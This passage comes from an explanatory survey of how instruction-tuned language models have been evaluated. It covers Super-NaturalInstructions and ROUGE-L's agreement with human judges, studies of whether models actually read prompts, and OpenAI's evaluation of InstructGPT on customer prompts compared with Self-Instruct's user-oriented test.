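In the track for other languages, copying the output of a solved example scored 50.3. GPT-3 and InstructGPT did hardly any better, at 51.3 and 52.8, while a multilingual Tk-Instruct scored 66.1. A score of about 50 would look respectable in the English track, but here it is almost no evidence that a model can follow instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is skewed toward English, with 1,040 of its 1,616 tasks in English only.

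### More tasks or more examples?

FLAN's scores were still rising when its developers ran out of task clusters to add. Wang and colleagues took the experiment much further, using a 3-billion-parameter T5. Performance grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks, up to all 757, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points.

Training on more examples of the same tasks stopped helping at about 64 per task. In ordinary fine-tuning, more examples usually help, so this suggests that the model was learning something common to many tasks. That could have been how to use a definition, or only what sort of answer these tasks tend to have.

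Scores also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. A 770-million-parameter model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). A research group that could not afford a larger model could therefore collect more tasks instead.

### Definitions compared with examples

The benchmark's format let Wang and colleagues test which parts of an instruction were useful. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on each combination of parts, then tested every model on every combination. The first column of scores below is for test prompts in the same format as the training prompts. The other columns are for test prompts that contained only a definition or only two solved examples.

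| Content of the training prompts | Same format in the test | Definition only | Two examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and task category | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| Definition | 45.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two correct examples | 49.3 | 22.4 | 49.3 |
| Definition, two correct examples | 54.3 | 42.1 | 49.0 |
| The same, with two incorrect examples | 54.3 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| The same, with explanations of the examples | 52.6 | 42.0 | 47.6 |
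| Definition, four correct examples | 53.5 | 42.4 | 48.7 |

A definition and two correct examples did better together than either did alone, and adding anything else did not help. Super-NaturalInstructions says that incorrect examples help "a little bit", but the score was 54.3 with or without them, and adding explanations lowered it.

In the strict zero-shot setting, the model trained and tested with definitions alone scored 45.0 on this benchmark. Two solved examples added more than nine points, so a substantial part of the benchmark's headline scores comes from examples that a user would not normally provide.

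Models trained on only one kind of instruction transferred poorly to the other. The model trained on examples scored 49.3 when given examples but 22.4 when given a definition, which was below the 33.3 of a model trained only on dataset names and categories. The model trained on definitions fell from 45.0 to 36.4 when given examples instead. Working from a description and working from examples therefore seem to be partly separate skills, at least in a model of this size, and a test whose prompts always contain both can't measure them separately.

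Training on both kinds mostly solved the problem, but it lowered scores by about three points when the test prompt was only a definition. The drop may be larger for small models. Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023), in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*, trained a T5 with 220 million parameters and tested it on the same 119 tasks with definitions alone. It scored 33.8 after training on definitions, but only 27.7 after training on definitions with an example attached. A plausible explanation is that the small model had learned to rely on the example.

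A definition also contains several sorts of information. Natural Instructions had kept its "things to avoid" in a separate field, but Wang and colleagues merged them into the definition, so anyone who wanted to study them had to pick them out again. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, sorted the contents of the English definitions into eight categories by hand. They then removed one or more categories at a time, retrained the model and tested it on prompts with the same omissions. The prompts always kept two solved examples. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter T5 on tasks that they had set aside from the training collection:

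| Definition in the prompt | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 |
| Without secondary details about the input and output | 52.2 |
| Without any description of the input | 51.6 |
| Without the labels and their meanings | 43.9 |
| No definition | 44.3 |

The label information accounted for the whole benefit of having a definition. The secondary details made up 44% of the text, but removing them lowered the model's score by less than two points. Those details include constraints on the output, the part of a definition closest to what IFEval would later test. They probably mattered so little partly because the solved examples already showed what an answer should look like, and partly because ROUGE-L doesn't check constraints directly.

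### Does ROUGE-L agree with people?

To check ROUGE-L against human judgment, Wang and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers, one from a model and one from the dataset. A model got credit when the worker considered its answer at least as good as the reference. They used ten questions from each of 60 English tasks, and Tk-Instruct got credit 77% of the time. Across the methods tested, the human and ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

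The correlation is good evidence that ROUGE-L put the methods in the right order, but it doesn't indicate how far to trust the score of a single answer or a small difference between two good models. Each data point is a method's average over hundreds of answers, so a wrong answer that scores too high can offset a wordy correct one that scores too low. The comparison also included only a few methods, which differed widely in quality.

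*SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides an example of the second problem. It compared human ratings of 12 models with several automatic scores, using 252 instructions modeled on real uses, such as suggesting blog posts and writing code. ROUGE-L had a high correlation with the human ratings, 0.933, and correctly put untuned models at the bottom. But it ranked an older model, text-davinci-003, first, and placed GPT-4 third and GPT-3.5-turbo fifth, when people had ranked those two first and second.

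In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) measured how often ROUGE-L agreed with human raters within individual tasks. Three people rated the correctness of several models' answers on 20 of the 119 English test tasks. ROUGE-L agreed with them on which of two answers was better, or that the two were equally good, at a rate of 0.90 on tasks with short answers but only 0.48 on tasks with long ones. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with the raters at rates of 0.93 and 0.58 when its prompt included the reference answer, but at only 0.50 on long answers without it. Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge model would therefore not have solved the problem in this study, though newer judges may well do better.

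Wang and colleagues list the benchmark's skew toward short outputs as a limitation, but ROUGE-L works best on short outputs. The benchmark's scores are therefore more trustworthy than ROUGE-L scores for essays or emails would be.

Individual scores can be badly wrong in both directions, as these examples show:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause | The second sentence is the cause. | Yes | 0.29 |
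| London, England | One Direction are from London, England | Yes | 0.50 |
| Glad you made it safe and sound. | Thank goodness you arrived without any issues. | Yes | 0.14 |
| B entails A | B contradicts A | No | 0.67 |
| The car's wheel is loose. | The car's wheel are loose. | No | 0.80 |

The reply about arriving safely comes from Aynetdinov and Akbik, whose human rater gave it the top grade though the only word it shares with the reference is "you". The wrong label comes from Doostmohammadi and colleagues, who point out that such labels can inflate a model's average score even if the model never answers correctly.

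The last row shows a grammar-correction exercise in which the model copied the faulty sentence unchanged. On grammar correction, and on rewriting tasks in general, a high score may mean only that the model copied the input, a problem Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This has a limited effect on the overall average, since copying the input scores only 14.2 across the English track.

The penalty for wordiness became more serious as models began to answer in full sentences. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), people judged 1,200 answers from four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and accepted 961 as correct. Those 961 answers averaged only 0.45 on F1, which combines precision and recall as ROUGE-L does but ignores word order. Lin notes that ROUGE-L can never exceed this kind of score, so the answers' ROUGE-L average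 would have been no higher.

The accepted answers averaged 0.85 when scored by recall alone, because extra words don't lower recall. Recall is therefore a fairer measure of whether an answer contains the right information. But "cause or effect" would also get full marks on the question about the difficult friend, so recall can't test whether the model kept to the requested format.

Word overlap can still be useful for scoring answers to open-ended requests. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU, the overlap score FLAN's developers used for translation, agreed with human judgments about as often as strong reward models, which are models trained to predict what people prefer. Models trained with BLEU as their reward also performed about as well on four benchmarks as models trained with a reward model. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same expression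 in many ways. It also needs at least one good reference answer for every request, which users' prompts to an assistant don't include.

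## Did good scores on unseen tasks mean that models were reading the instructions?

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct all improved on kinds of task that their developers had kept out of training. According to Kung and Peng, gains like these led people to believe that the models had learned to follow instructions. The reasoning is that a model that has never practised a task can only learn what to do from the description. But the input and the list of permitted answers can also reveal the task, and a model that knows only the permitted answers can get a fair score by guessing. Researchers can test whether a model relies on the description by changing only that part of the prompt. If it does, its score should change.

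### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, which T0's developers had excluded from its training. Their main test set was RTE, where the answer is "yes" if the premise supports the hypothesis and "no" otherwise. The templates fell into five categories:

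| Category | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that …?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as …?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

T0++, the version of T0 with the most training data, scored 78% without any solved examples, both with the template "Are we justified in saying …?" and with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have always answered "yes" and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template contained an irrelevant remark about Middle English losing its inflections.

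The averages are less damning than these results for individual templates. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did worse with irrelevant and extremely misleading templates, but not with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which is the same size, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other category. Sensitivity to wording therefore increased with model size and with the amount of instruction tuning, at least among these three models.

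Webson and Pavlick also gave models solved examples. They fine-tuned models on these examples, from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to T5 and T0 (11 billion), and put 16 examples in the prompt for GPT-3 (175 billion). Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones for all these models. This is weaker evidence that models ignore instructions, because solved examples reveal the task regardless of the template.

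Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found it was wrong. With the remark about Middle English, people scored 79% on inference, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75%. The researchers had picked easy sentence pairs, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 72%. But they show that people, too, tend to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first when they have no instructions. An irrelevant remark contains no instruction to disobey, so a good score with one is not a sign that the model failed to read it.

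Misleading prompts do contain an instruction, and people and models responded to them differently. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the correct answer to the misleading question was the opposite of the correct inference answer. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on inference. On the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference, so they got the actual question wrong every time, though each misleading prompt had only five pairs. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its results varied a lot between prompts.

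In a small pilot, some participants got a misleading instruction along with feedback based on the inference labels. One who had been told to look for paraphrases soon worked out that the real task was inference. People can therefore also disregard an instruction when examples contradict it, which is another reason to give more weight to the zero-shot results.

### A guesser that knows only the labels

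Kung and Peng looked at the training stage instead. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, using between 10 and 800 examples per task, and simplified the task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the labels. One original definition, for example, described a task in which the model had to choose which of two possible middles made a story incoherent. They reduced it to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most tasks with free-text answers, they removed the definition.

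Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those trained and tested with the originals. The result was similar for the 3-billion-parameter T0 on its own training data, where it scored 60.69 overall with simplified prompts and 61.93 with the originals.

The Super-NaturalInstructions prompts in this experiment also contained two solved examples, from which a model could work out much of the definition. In another experiment, Kung and Peng therefore replaced the correct example in the training prompts with one that had the right form but a wrong answer. This made hardly any difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and correct examples had only a slight advantage at 200. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower the scores, mostly on tasks such as completing the analogy "soda : can, water : ?" The tuned models were therefore using the content of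 the examples in the test prompts.

To find out what the models had gained from tuning, Kung and Peng compared them with a program that picks a permitted label at random. These are the results on classification tasks, where an answer had to match the reference exactly:

| Method | Answers that were valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
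| Random guesser | 100% | 42.6% |

With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, about 39 percentage points above the untuned model. The guesser, which reads only the list of labels, gets about 30 of those points. Someone who compared only the tuned and untuned models could easily mistake most of the gain for an improvement at the tasks.

The tuned model could also have reached 43% by solving some tasks well and failing others, so the matching scores don't prove that it was guessing. Kung and Peng say only that the improvement may come from learning the output format and guessing.

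The full definitions did have a small advantage in ROUGE-L on classification tasks, partly because ROUGE-L gives credit for partly correct answers. In one task, the model has to say what a number in a text refers to, and most of the correct answers are the label "REFERENCE" followed by a word from the text. The definition uses the word "reference" eight times. A model trained on the full definitions predicted this label 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the simplified ones. It scored 33.8 ROUGE-L points higher on this task, although neither model got any of the "REFERENCE" answers exactly right.

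### Learning a format and following an instruction

A model has learned an output format if, for example, it answers "cause" or "effect" instead of writing a paragraph. To follow the instruction, it must also use the description to decide which of the two to write. Format is part of following instructions, since a user who asks for one word doesn't want six. But a model can learn to give short answers from training on many tasks that require them, and it will then produce validly formatted answers whether or not it uses the current instruction.

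T0, by contrast, scored 34.03% on the classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, well below the guesser. When forced to choose a valid label, it scored 51.31%, almost nine points above the guesser. Neither a low score nor a respectable one shows whether a model understood the task.

There is also direct evidence that some models use definitions. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, which its developers had made by tuning the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on 52,000 machine-generated instructions and answers. They did not train it further. Its ROUGE-L score on free-text tasks fell from 44.40 to 34.80 when they removed the definitions. On classification tasks, where the simplified definitions still listed the labels, its accuracy fell only from 45.08% to 41.66%. Alpaca was clearly using the definitions to some extent, although some of the larger drop may have occurred because prompts without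 a definition were unfamiliar to it.

When Kung and Peng tuned Alpaca on Super-NaturalInstructions, the version trained and tested on simplified definitions scored only about three points lower on both kinds of task than the version with full ones. This shows that a model can learn to manage without definitions on this benchmark. It doesn't show that a model ignores definitions when it has them, and neither does the main experiment with T5. FLAN's developers had found a larger benefit from instructions: their model scored about eight points higher on average when trained with instructions than when trained with only dataset names in their place.

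How much a definition matters also depends on the model's size and on which part is missing. Yin and colleagues removed the explanations of what each label meant, retrained their models and tested them on classification tasks. The score of a T5 with 770 million parameters, the size that Kung and Peng used, fell by less than three points, while that of the 3-billion-parameter T5 fell by more than nine. A result from a 770-million-parameter model may therefore not carry over to larger ones, although size isn't the whole explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lost less than three points in Kung and Peng's version of the experiment.

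Yin and colleagues also separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from tasks with new labels. For familiar labels, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered the score by 13 points. The drop makes sense if the model was using the explanations, because a label such as "yes" can mean different things in different tasks. For new labels, removing the list lowered the score by almost 16 points.

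But the models needed little of the text. Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that deleted phrases from a definition whenever this did not hurt the model's performance on a set of labelled examples. They then tested the shortened definitions on other examples of the same tasks. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 53.1 with only 41% of the text left, up from 50.3 with the full definitions. The algorithm sometimes deleted the main verb, the word that names the action. When Yin and colleagues instead shuffled the words of the definitions, the model scored 48.6, roughly halfway between its scores with no definition and with an intact one.

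Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried something similar on newer models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled some of the words in the training instructions, and the models did about as well as those tuned on clean instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 65.8% after tuning on clean instructions and 66.0% after tuning on garbled ones. But it had also scored 65.8% before any tuning, so we can't tell from these scores whether the quality of the instructions matters.

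*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that pretrained models follow instructions after response tuning, which is fine-tuning on desirable answers alone, without the instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports the same result and attributes the ability to pretraining. If so, tuning may teach a model little more than what an answer looks like, even though the tuned model does follow instructions. Kung and Peng would then be right about what tuning adds, but their experiments would not settle what the tuned model can do. They acknowledge in their limitations section that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions.

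### Labels that go against habit

A tester can check whether a model follows an instruction or just guesses by giving one that makes the usual answer wrong. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) did this by changing the words that a model must use for its answers. A verbalizer is a mapping from a dataset's labels to output words. For film reviews, the natural mapping uses "positive" for positive reviews and "negative" for negative ones. A neutral mapping might use "foo" and "bar" instead, and a flipped mapping swaps "positive" and "negative". The prompt states the mapping, so the model doesn't have to work it out from examples.

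On a task with two labels, different kinds of behavior would ideally produce these accuracies:

| Behavior | Natural mapping | Neutral mapping | Flipped mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task and uses the stated mapping | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Solves the task but answers in the usual words | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks one of the two permitted words at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most benchmarks use only the natural mapping, which can't distinguish the first two rows. Li and colleagues also reversed the approach of held-out testing by pairing familiar tasks with strange instructions, whereas FLAN's and T0's developers tried to make sure that the task was new to the model.

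The test used nine datasets with two labels each. The models included Flan-T5, a later family of instruction-tuned T5 models (80 million to 11 billion parameters), Vicuna (7 and 13 billion), OPT-IML (1.3 and 30 billion), and several OpenAI models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The open models did worse with neutral mappings than with natural ones, but the gap almost disappeared for the strongest OpenAI models. With flipped mappings, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they must often have been solving the task and giving the usual label instead of the one the instructions called for.

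When Li and colleagues swapped the datasets' own label names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged around 50%, which the paper compares to random guessing. But the results for individual datasets suggest that the models followed the instruction on some datasets and disregarded it on others. On film reviews, ChatGPT did one point better with swapped labels than with normal ones, and GPT-4 only five points worse. On SICK, an inference dataset, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points. To fall that far on a task with two labels, a model has to give the usual label almost every time.

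Li and colleagues suggest that swapping the labels is harder for inference than for sentiment because inference needs more reasoning. In line with this, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both did much better on inference when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Averaged over all nine datasets, however, ChatGPT still scored 16.8 points lower than with normal labels, and GPT-4 24.3 points lower.

These are 2023 models, but size still matters in more recent tests. In a 2026 experiment, Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to give wrong answers on purpose. On school science questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the model with 0.8 billion parameters still gave the correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. On sentiment questions, models of every size had high ordinary accuracy, so those scores gave little indication of how much the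 models differed in following the instruction to answer wrongly. The wording of the instruction made the most difference for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which fell between ignoring such instructions and following them. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) similarly tests models on counterintuitive requests, such as a ban on bullet points.

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) used verbalizer manipulation to study how extending a language model to handle images affects its instruction following. They trained Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters respectively, on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common dataset of questions about images. The models then scored lower on the text tasks, though the decline was smaller when the training data included instructions about output format. But Shiono and colleagues scored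 answers by word overlap, so wordier answers could explain some of the decline, rather than failure to use the stated mapping.

Swapping labels tests instruction following only if the instruction says to swap them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters solved examples with swapped labels, while the instruction still asked for an ordinary classification. After eight examples, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the swapped label for 52.6% of film reviews and the correct label for the rest. The low rate of swapping could mean that the model can't learn to swap labels from a few examples. It could also mean that both the examples and the conflicting instruction influenced the model, and a model that followed the instruction would have appeared to fail.

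### What can a held-out score show?

If a model does better on a held-out task than guessing among the permitted answers would, its training on other tasks helped, but the score doesn't show how much of that help came from reading the task description. To find out, the tester needs a second instruction that calls for a different answer to the same input, as when FLAN had to translate the same sentence into French or German. The distinction matters in practice, since the failures with misleading prompts and flipped labels show that a model can follow one instruction and ignore another of the same kind.

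Some test questions are also much better suited to this purpose than others. If a passage comes with the answer "yes", that answer could be right for many different instructions, while a French translation is right for very few. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, proposed a way to measure this for the examples in a training set. They have a language model write several other instructions that a user might plausibly give for the same input, without showing it the answer. A second model then computes how probable the answer is under each instruction:

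TSS = log p(Y | I, X) − log [(1/K) Σₖ p(Y | Iₖ, X)]

Here X is the input, Y is the answer, I is the true instruction, and I₁ to I_K are the alternatives (the experiments used four). If an answer has a probability of 0.6 under the true instruction and an average of 0.2 under the alternatives, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the average is also 0.6, the score is zero, and the instruction contributes nothing to predicting the answer. The score depends on the alternatives, since implausible ones make almost any answer look specific to its instruction.

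The score describes an example, not how well a model follows instructions, and Kadasi and colleagues used it only to select training data. A tester could use the same calculation to find test questions that a model might answer correctly without the instruction. Selecting training data by the score helped only slightly. Kadasi and colleagues tuned models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on the top 5% of examples, ranked by the basic score or a variant that also accounts for answer quality. The best version beat a random 5% in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain over all nine was only 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. Even this gain is probably overstated, because they picked the best version for each combination after seeing the results.

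## Why did prompts written by users replace academic tasks?

The tests for FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct used tasks that researchers had put together for research. These included deciding whether one sentence implies another, which few people outside a laboratory need to do. From early 2021, OpenAI could see what people wanted from an instruction-following model, because its customers were using a first version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used those customers' requests to evaluate the later versions.

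### How OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models. Customers saw a notice there that the company might train future models on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and split the rest by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test set. The test set contained 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, and half were 49 tokens or shorter.

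FLAN's developers had kept whole types of tasks out of training. Here only the customers were new, and they might well ask for the same kinds of things as earlier customers.

Labelers sorted another set of prompts from the same source by use. The researchers made up the examples below to resemble real prompts.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% | A short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
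| General questions | 12.4% | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted" |
| Summarizing | 4.2% | "Summarize this for a second-grade student" |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic someone is being, from 1 to 10 |
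| Questions about supplied material | 2.6% | "What is the moral of the story?" |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | List all the place names in a news article |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label its data and grade the answers. For each prompt, a labeler scored every model's answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes/no questions about it. These included whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction, whether it made up facts, and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the prompt. The labeler then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

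The guidelines called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually prioritized the last two. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The rankings were the main result, and they covered much more than whether the model had followed the user's instructions.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers, most of them written by labelers for this purpose. Labelers then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is:

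P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a probability of about 73% of being preferred. In the last stage, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that earned a high reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior. RLHF thus trains a model toward the same kind of judgment that this evaluation measures.

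Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons (ranges are 95% confidence intervals). When GPT-3's prompt included solved examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

### FLAN and T0 data on customers' prompts

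GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on the data for T0++, with about a million examples each. For each copy, they kept the version from training that their reward model scored highest, which if anything favored these baselines. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78 ± 4% of the time against the FLAN copy and 79 ± 4% against the T0 copy.

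These percentages reflect two differences, since InstructGPT had both different data and an additional training method. The first-stage model, which had learned only from sample answers, allows a better comparison of the data. Labelers preferred the FLAN copy to this model only 29.8 ± 2% of the time and the T0 copy 26.8 ± 2% of the time. The paper's introduction understates this gap when it calls the two copies "slightly worse" than the first-stage model.

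The first-stage model had trained on about 13,000 prompts, while each copy had trained on almost 900,000 examples. Labelers, rather than customers, had written nearly nine in ten of the 13,000 prompts. So for training, it seems to have been enough that the prompts resembled users' requests, even if real users hadn't written them.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first is that academic datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that it is difficult for academic datasets to cover the variety of inputs that users care about. The researchers didn't test how much each reason contributed. They still thought that models should be able to do academic tasks,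 and that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

The first reason applies to tests as much as to training data. Neither rank classification nor ROUGE-L could have graded responses to most of these customers' requests, because rank classification needs a list of permitted answers and ROUGE-L is most reliable when answers are short.

The same paper includes academic tests, and they give a very different impression of InstructGPT. These are zero-shot scores for the two 175-billion-parameter models:

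| Dataset | Measure | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage) | F1 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD, version 2 (reading comprehension) | F1 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| French to English translation | BLEU | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Accuracy | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| RTE (inference) | Accuracy | 56.3 | 66.8 |

Some of the losses may come from wordier answers, because F1 penalizes extra words. But these scores alone gave little reason to expect that people would choose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

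### The same models on two tests

Tk-Instruct had scored almost ten points higher than InstructGPT on Super-NaturalInstructions. This doesn't directly contradict the results from OpenAI's labelers, because they never graded Tk-Instruct. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct comparison, because it tests a set of related models in both ways.

The main aim of Self-Instruct was to have GPT-3 write its own training data. The researchers started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and used them as examples to prompt GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more instructions with inputs and answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, although only 54% of a sample of 200 examples had a valid instruction, input and answer.

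Self-Instruct used two tests. The first used the 119 English test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with definitions and no solved examples. For the second, the researchers wrote 252 instructions, because they considered most of the benchmark's tasks to be research exercises, skewed toward classification. They thought of areas where people might use a language model, such as email, social media and programming, and wrote requests for each. One asks for the pros and cons of a remote-working policy, and another for a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles.

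The researchers who wrote these requests doubted that automatic scores or ordinary crowdworkers could handle many of them, so two of the researchers graded the answers themselves. The four grades, from best to worst, were for answers that were valid and satisfying, were acceptable with minor flaws, had significant errors, or were irrelevant.

| Model | Super-NaturalInstructions (ROUGE-L) | User-oriented: satisfying | User-oriented: satisfying or acceptable |
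|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0 of 252 | 1 of 252 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own instructions | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |

The first four models, which had not trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, ranked in the same order on both tests. The last two had trained on it, and they scored highest on the benchmark but gave fewer satisfying answers than either InstructGPT or the model tuned only on its own instructions.

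Wang and colleagues attribute the high benchmark scores to the similar style and format of the training and test instructions. This doesn't explain why the benchmark's data hurt performance on the second test. When they added it to GPT-3's own instructions, the ROUGE-L score on the benchmark rose by almost 12 points, but the number of satisfying answers on the second test fell from 112 to 83. They concluded from the benchmark that the two kinds of data complement each other, but the second test showed the opposite. A plausible explanation is that Super-NaturalInstructions mostly rewards short answers, so a model trained on it answers too briefly when a user asks for an email.

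Tk-Instruct scored 46.0 on the first test, about five points above InstructGPT, but wasn't included in the second. The InstructGPT in the table was trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so RLHF can't have caused the reversal.

The second test had its own biases. The researchers graded their own model, although they saw the answers in random order with the models' names hidden. The 252 instructions also resembled the 175 starting tasks more closely than the benchmark's definitions did (average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.21). Both biases could have helped the model tuned on its own instructions, but they wouldn't have helped InstructGPT, which also did much better than the models trained on the benchmark's data.

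The two graders agreed fairly well. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 on whether an answer was at least acceptable.

Two later versions of InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gave 168 and 192 satisfying answers. Wang and colleagues didn't run them on Super-NaturalInstructions because OpenAI had trained them on recent user data, which probably included the test questions. This was a problem for held-out testing in general. The developers of FLAN and T0 knew what was in their instruction-tuning data, but an outsider testing a commercial model could no longer be sure that any published task was new to it.

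### How far can the customer test be trusted?

Most of the prompts in OpenAI's evaluation came from people already using an earlier InstructGPT. These users had presumably learned to write prompts that suited it, and those who found it useless may have stopped writing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of which are the beginning of a text for the model to continue. The results were similar. This mostly answers the objection for GPT-3, but the published ratings of the FLAN and T0 copies are for prompts written for InstructGPT.

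InstructGPT had also trained on prompts from the same source as the test, while the FLAN and T0 copies had trained on quite different data. Tk-Instruct had a similar advantage on Super-NaturalInstructions. Each model did best on requests like those it had trained on, so neither result shows which was better at following instructions in general. The argument for the customer test is that its prompts were much closer to what people wanted from a model.

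The prompts still came from a particular group of users. OpenAI had admitted most of its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees' contacts, and about 96% of the data was in English. The prompts were also private, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test.

The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted without knowing how the answer would be used. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Someone who types "start with where" may want something specific, but a labeler can only guess what. This problem is tolerable for most of the prompts, since anyone can tell roughly what a person asking for five career ideas wants. It matters more for requests that depend on taste or on circumstances the customer left out.

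Labelers also disagreed with one another. Those who had produced the training data agreed on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, and a separate group that had produced none of it agreed on 77.3 ± 1.3%. These rates are similar to those in an earlier summarization project, where researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one labeler.

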